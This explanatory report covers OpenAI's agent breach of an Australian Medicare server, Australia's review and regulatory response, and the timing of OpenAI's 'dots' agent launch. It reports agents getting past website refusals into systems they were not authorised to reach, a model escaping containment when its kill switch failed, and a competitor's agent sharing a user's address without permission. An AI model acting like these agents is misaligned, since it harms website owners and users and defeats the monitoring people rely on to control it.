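Placing independent experts inside OpenAI would address the weakness Kwon had conceded. An expert with a duty to report could have warned Services Australia in August, when the company found the breach, and could also check figures such as the share of computing power spent on alignment. How useful the experts would be depends on how much they could see and whether OpenAI could remove them. The plan would also need cooperation from companies based mainly in the United States, over which the Australian government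 has limited power.

Australia has more leverage to enforce the early-access condition, because AI companies want to build there. OpenAI is involved in a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. But the condition covers only models trained in the country, and an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere. The condition would have helped with the June model only if OpenAI had planned to train it in Australia.

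### What the government has done so far

At the end of September, the government also ordered departments to urgently review the cybersecurity of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In October, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find vulnerabilities in a widely used programming language. That episode was unrelated to OpenAI's agents, but it supported the case for checking old systems quickly.

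The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the rapid review. The department's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, required the review to examine how well the government had prepared for and responded to the incident, what AI companies should have to report, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The review was not set up to establish what had happened inside OpenAI. Services Australia helped conduct it, although the agency's own handling of OpenAI's email was an obvious subject for the review.

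The public can read the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them. Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place" and that Australians should feel enormous confidence. Nobody outside government can check his summary against the report. There is some reason to doubt it, since the Medicare server accepted commands without a password and its operator learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

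Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator on 10 November. It could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute, an existing government body, would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people.

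### A duty to report

Kwon and Orr both told the committee that their companies would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Their support makes a law easier to pass, but it commits them to little until the government decides the deadline, the penalties and what counts as an incident. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation sets no reporting rule or start date.

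If Australia had already required companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach, which it found on 11 August, by 14 August. Services Australia could then have closed the hole almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To do that, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents properly.

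The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline, because a rule limited to successful intrusions would miss failed attempts like the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare. The review therefore suggested ways to encourage companies to report near misses, including legal protection for those that do. Bot Mutiny quotes the review's comparison of this protection with Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company shares about a cyber incident.

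Such protection makes sense if most incidents are like the Medicare breach, which the victim would probably never have found. A company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason not to search thoroughly. But the protection could also make it harder to penalise a company for what it reports. The recommendations leave the government to decide how far a prompt confession should count in a company's favour.

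The committee's final report, released in November, contains more than 40 recommendations, many about copyright, workplaces and small businesses, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee backed the safety regulator and called for a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI.

It also recommended giving the Australian Signals Directorate early access to the most advanced models. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress approved but said in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* that the head start "only counts if it reaches the businesses being attacked". The same is true of government agencies such as Services Australia, which needed a warning it could act on, whoever gave it.

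As of early December 2026, none of the committee's recommendations is law, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. A company that found its agent inside an Australian server now would face largely the same rules as OpenAI did in August.

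## How observers in Australia read the timing

Very few people in Australia publicly connected the launch of dots with the apology. Kelly Mills did so most clearly in *OpenAI unveils autonomous agents days after Australia apology*, written on 30 September 2026 for Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. She noted that the announcement came "only days after" the apology and at "a sensitive time for OpenAI".

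"Sensitive" is a mild word. It could mean that the launch was unwise, or only that OpenAI was under more scrutiny than usual, and the rest of Mills's article fits the second meaning better. She did not write that OpenAI should have waited, and she quoted nobody who thought so. She also gave the company some credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, writing that it had "taken a step back with AI" after the Australian incident.

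Facts she reported further down could support a sharper criticism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and Altman had publicly agreed. Launching an autonomous agent soon afterwards was compatible with that position, though it may seem inconsistent, because Amodei was writing about more capable models and dots ran on one that OpenAI had released almost four weeks earlier. OpenAI was holding back its next model that week while finding new uses for the current one.

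### Who else made the link

It is hard to find an Australian other than Mills who criticised the timing of the launch. Guardian Australia followed the breach closely but does not appear to have done so, and neither does The Conversation, which publishes commentary by academics. Toby Walsh, who wants AI executives to face criminal liability, and the senators David Pocock and David Shoebridge do not appear to have criticised it either. The ABC, Crikey or the Financial Review may have carried a similar remark, and people probably made the point on social media, but there is little sign that it became part of the Australian argument about OpenAI.

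The technology news site iTnews took a different angle, at least in its headline, *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent* (2026). The story appeared in the site's list of latest stories near one about the government ordering a stocktake of its old computer systems. The breach had prompted the stocktake, but a reader scanning the headlines would have seen no obvious connection between it and the product launch.

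Information Age did not pursue the connection either. Its reporter Tom Williams covered Kwon's hearing on 6 October in an article that mentioned OpenAI's blog post apology and linked to Mills's report on dots as the source.

Several things probably explain the lack of interest. The keynote began at about 3am on a Wednesday in eastern Australia, and it was unclear whether Australians could buy the product. Ministers were also busy with their own systems. Richard Marles, then acting home affairs minister, said in a statement that Mills quoted, "We can't wait for an old system to fail before replacing it." Australians who were angry with OpenAI already had a stronger complaint, because the company had known about a break-in for a month without telling them.

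### Comments on the breach alone

Much of the Australian criticism came too early to be about the launch. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) appeared on 24 September, shortly after Albanese's announcement. The AIMN's *Monash expert* (2026), a Monash University media release, followed on 27 September. In it, a software engineering researcher discussed whether technical measures can keep AI agents within limits and what safeguards are needed when agents cross them. Both questions apply to dots as much as to the June agent, but the researcher was commenting two days before anyone other than OpenAI and its testers could have compared the two.

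Later comments are easier to misread as criticism of the timing. On 6 October, a week after dots went on sale, Pearlman wrote from Sydney that until AI companies can secure their technology and handle breaches reliably, "all the public may hear is a succession of apologies". He did not mention dots, although his "until" sounds like a demand that OpenAI hold off. He was discussing whether OpenAI and Anthropic could win enough public trust to expand in Australia, where they want data centres and research labs.

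Briskey's description of the breach as "utterly unacceptable" and the calls for criminal charges were also about what happened in June and the delay that followed. Counting them as objections to the launch would greatly overstate how common such objections were in Australia.

### How the launch looked from abroad

Writers outside Australia were more willing to question the timing of the launch. OpenAI had made two embarrassing announcements on Monday 28 September, the apology to Australia and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Foreign reporters usually discussed the launch alongside the cancellation and left out the apology.

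TechSpot made the most direct comment, writing that it "might not be an ideal time" to release a product with so much potential control, because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than 24 hours earlier. AsiaOne made the same connection in its headline, *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Scribner wrote that the announcements came as OpenAI faced "intense scrutiny" over whether it could safely control increasingly autonomous systems, and mentioned the withheld model but not Australia.

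This choice is understandable because many of their readers use ChatGPT and would have used the cancelled model, while few had heard of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

In the Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, Huamani (2026) focused on Altman's silence on stage about the security concerns around OpenAI's most advanced models and about the model it had just scrapped. Altman ended by saying that there are parts of life "we cannot and should not automate". Huamani did not mention the breach or the apology either.

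Altman said more off stage. He took questions from reporters at the event, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* describes him and other executives making an effort that day to reassure users that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra. The two accounts are compatible if he saved the subject for reporters. OpenAI had also published its apology and its decision on the model the day before, so leaving them out of a product presentation did not hide them. But the people in the hall build software on OpenAI's models, so they had a practical reason to want to hear about agents that exceed their instructions.

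Another foreign criticism was about the dots' appearance. Wright (2026), in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, wrote that OpenAI had been in "triage mode" for months after reports of its agents breaking into other organisations, with the Hugging Face attack the best-known example. Wright thought the company had designed dots to look like cuddly sidekicks to counter that reputation. This objection depends less on the launch date, because a friendly face on an agent that might overstep would be just as misleading at any other time.

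The bluntest comparison of the apology with the launch came from Patrick (2026), in a post on the social network Mastodon on 30 September. He listed the apology to Australia under Monday and "always-on agents with their own computers and cuddly avatars" under Tuesday, and added, "I cannot make this up." Nothing in the post indicates that he is Australian. The post is evidence that the contrast was easy to notice, but it doesn't show how many people noticed it.

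| Source | Based in Australia? | What it set beside the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Information Age | Yes | The apology, and the withheld model |
| iTnews | Yes | Rivalry with Meta, in its headline |
| Patrick | Unknown | The apology |
| TechSpot | No | The withheld model |
| AsiaOne | No | The withheld model |
| Scribner | No | The withheld model and general doubts about control |
| Huamani | No | The withheld model and Altman's silence about it |
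| Wright | No | Earlier break-ins, especially at Hugging Face |

### The criticism as an argument

Mills, Patrick and TechSpot put events side by side and mostly left readers to work out what was wrong. Readers could conclude that the launch was tactless, because OpenAI should have waited a while after apologizing before promoting more agents, or that it was premature, because OpenAI did not yet have its agents under control.

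It helps to imagine OpenAI launching exactly the same product a month later, with no further safety work. The launch would no longer have looked tactless, but it would have been just as premature. The second complaint is therefore the more serious one. Nobody in Australia seems to have set it out in full, but it would go roughly like this:

1. Dots are the same kind of system as the agents in the June breach.
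2. When OpenAI launched dots, it had not shown that it had fixed the cause of the breach.
3. A company that is apologising for its agents should not widen their use until it has shown this.

If all three are true, OpenAI should not have launched dots on 29 September. Each is open to challenge.

### Are dots the same kind of system?

Dots and the system behind the breach are both agents, but so are many other products, including coding agents that have never caused problems for a government. The argument holds only if dots share the fault that caused the breach, which was a tendency to get around a refusal.

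OpenAI's best reply is that dots use a different model and have safeguards that the internal model lacked. This is a good reply for some of what a dot does, such as proactive research. According to TechSpot, a dot's tools are read-only during that research and cannot control a browser, so it has little opportunity to do what the June agent did.

The reply is weaker when the owner asks a dot for something. An owner could ask how much the government spends on skin medicines in Victorian towns, the question that led to the June incident. The dot could then use a working browser to visit the same kinds of public websites. If a site refused its request, the outcome would depend on GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's monitoring. In OpenAI's launch-day tests of dots, the model still sometimes tried to get around barriers.

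It is harder to tell whether the launch increased the total risk to other people's websites. Having more agents on the live internet creates more chances for one to misbehave. But companies run models through enormous numbers of tasks in training, and OpenAI had just cut its research environments off from the live internet. The first few weeks of dots, with a small group of subscribers, may have involved far fewer risky sessions than OpenAI's research had in June. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to compare the two.

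### Had OpenAI fixed the cause?

The breach happened because the model was prone to going where it shouldn't, the research environment gave it a live connection, and OpenAI's monitoring missed what it did. In the apology, OpenAI listed changes that dealt with the live connection and said its monitoring would now catch such activity. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day, which shows that it is at least willing to give up a major release over bad test results, even shortly before its biggest event of the year.

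This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's research practices, but a weaker defence of dots, which need live websites. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but also that its newest model had got worse at staying within its task. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. OpenAI is selling dots on their persistence, the same trait that took the June agent past its first refusals.

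There were other signs that the work was unfinished. In the headline of a separate story, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training because a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Patrick also mentioned a pause in tool-use training, and dated it to the same Monday as the apology. Pausing was responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had its agents firmly under control by Tuesday, even if the problem was in research and not in a product. OpenAI was also still searching for past incidents, and disclosed the fire service incident three days after the launch.

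So the second premise is true as stated. OpenAI could fairly object that it sets an impossible standard, since nobody knows how to prove that an AI agent will never overstep. A fairer test would be whether OpenAI had shown that dots rarely overstep on live websites, and that when they do, it would notice quickly and tell the website's owner.

OpenAI had published real evidence of improvement on the first part, though mostly from simulations. It had very little evidence on the second by 29 September, because its quicker handling of the fire service incident came after that date.

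### Should OpenAI have waited?

The third premise is about what an apology commits a company to. Carmakers don't usually stop selling last year's model because a prototype has crashed, unless the two have the same brakes. By that standard, after one of its experiments misbehaved, OpenAI had to take particular care with products that might share the fault, including dots, but it did not have to freeze every agent it sold.

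One defence is that OpenAI launched dots for paying users who accept its terms, choose which apps to connect, and can decide that the convenience is worth the risk. With ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the owner authorises each payment with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *release notes* (2026).

This is the weakest of the replies, because a subscriber cannot consent on behalf of the websites a dot visits. Some website owners already object to agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and TechSpot reports that Amazon was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well. A state health department with a forgotten access key on a public page probably can't block agents as Amazon can, or won't know that it needs to.

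Accepting the terms doesn't always protect the user either. TechSpot describes a case in which Muse, a competitor's product, gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. The user had presumably agreed to Muse's terms.

OpenAI has a better defence in the limited size of the launch. It first offered dots on expensive subscriptions in some markets and let people in gradually. Customers could also already use GPT-6 Astra as an agent in OpenAI's existing products, so postponing dots would not have taken agents off the internet. The launch added an agent that keeps its access for months, continues working when its owner is away and looks for work by itself. These are significant additions, but a smaller step than going from no agents to millions.

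Anyone who accepts the third premise should object at least as strongly to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when the company knew about the Medicare breach but had not yet told Services Australia. By 29 September, the Australian government knew about the flaw and could protect itself. The earlier release drew no comparable complaint about timing because the public did not yet know about the breach.

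### What the calendar rules out

OpenAI did not choose the date of DevDay with the apology in mind. A copy of the event's save-the-date page from 9 June 2026 already lists the conference for 29 September in San Francisco. The copy dates from nine days before the agent entered the Medicare portal and about two months before OpenAI discovered what the agent had done.

This rules out the possibility that OpenAI scheduled the conference to distract from the apology, but it doesn't settle much else. The page gave a date and a city but no products, so OpenAI could still decide what to announce. It could evidently change its plans late, since it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before.

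Dropping dots from the programme would have hurt OpenAI, because Meta had released Muse three weeks earlier and an audience was waiting. Altman could instead have shown dots on stage and opened them to customers after Kwon's hearing on 6 October. OpenAI was letting subscribers in by stages anyway, and some were still waiting two weeks after the conference, so the first customers would have waited only about a week longer. This short delay would have dealt with most of the complaint about tact, but it would have done little for the complaint about safety unless OpenAI had used the time to test dots further or let outsiders test them.

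OpenAI also had some choice over when to apologise. It published its apology five days after Albanese made the breach public. It needed some of that time to cover all four bodies, because it did not notify the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September. But it could have apologised for the Medicare breach at once and added the others later, which would have fit the lesson Kwon said the company had learned about sharing partial information.

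With the conference date fixed and the breach already public, apologising on Monday was still better than waiting until Wednesday. If OpenAI had waited, it would have launched autonomous agents without having apologised, and critics would have had a much stronger case. There is no public evidence that it chose Monday so that news of dots would draw attention away from the apology. The launch didn't have that effect in Australia, where the breach stayed in the headlines during the hearing and afterwards.

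The launch and the apology came so close together largely because OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach. If it had warned Services Australia when it found the intrusion in mid-August, the public disclosure and the apology would probably have come weeks before DevDay. The launch would then have looked much less tactless, but it would have raised the same questions about whether dots were ready.
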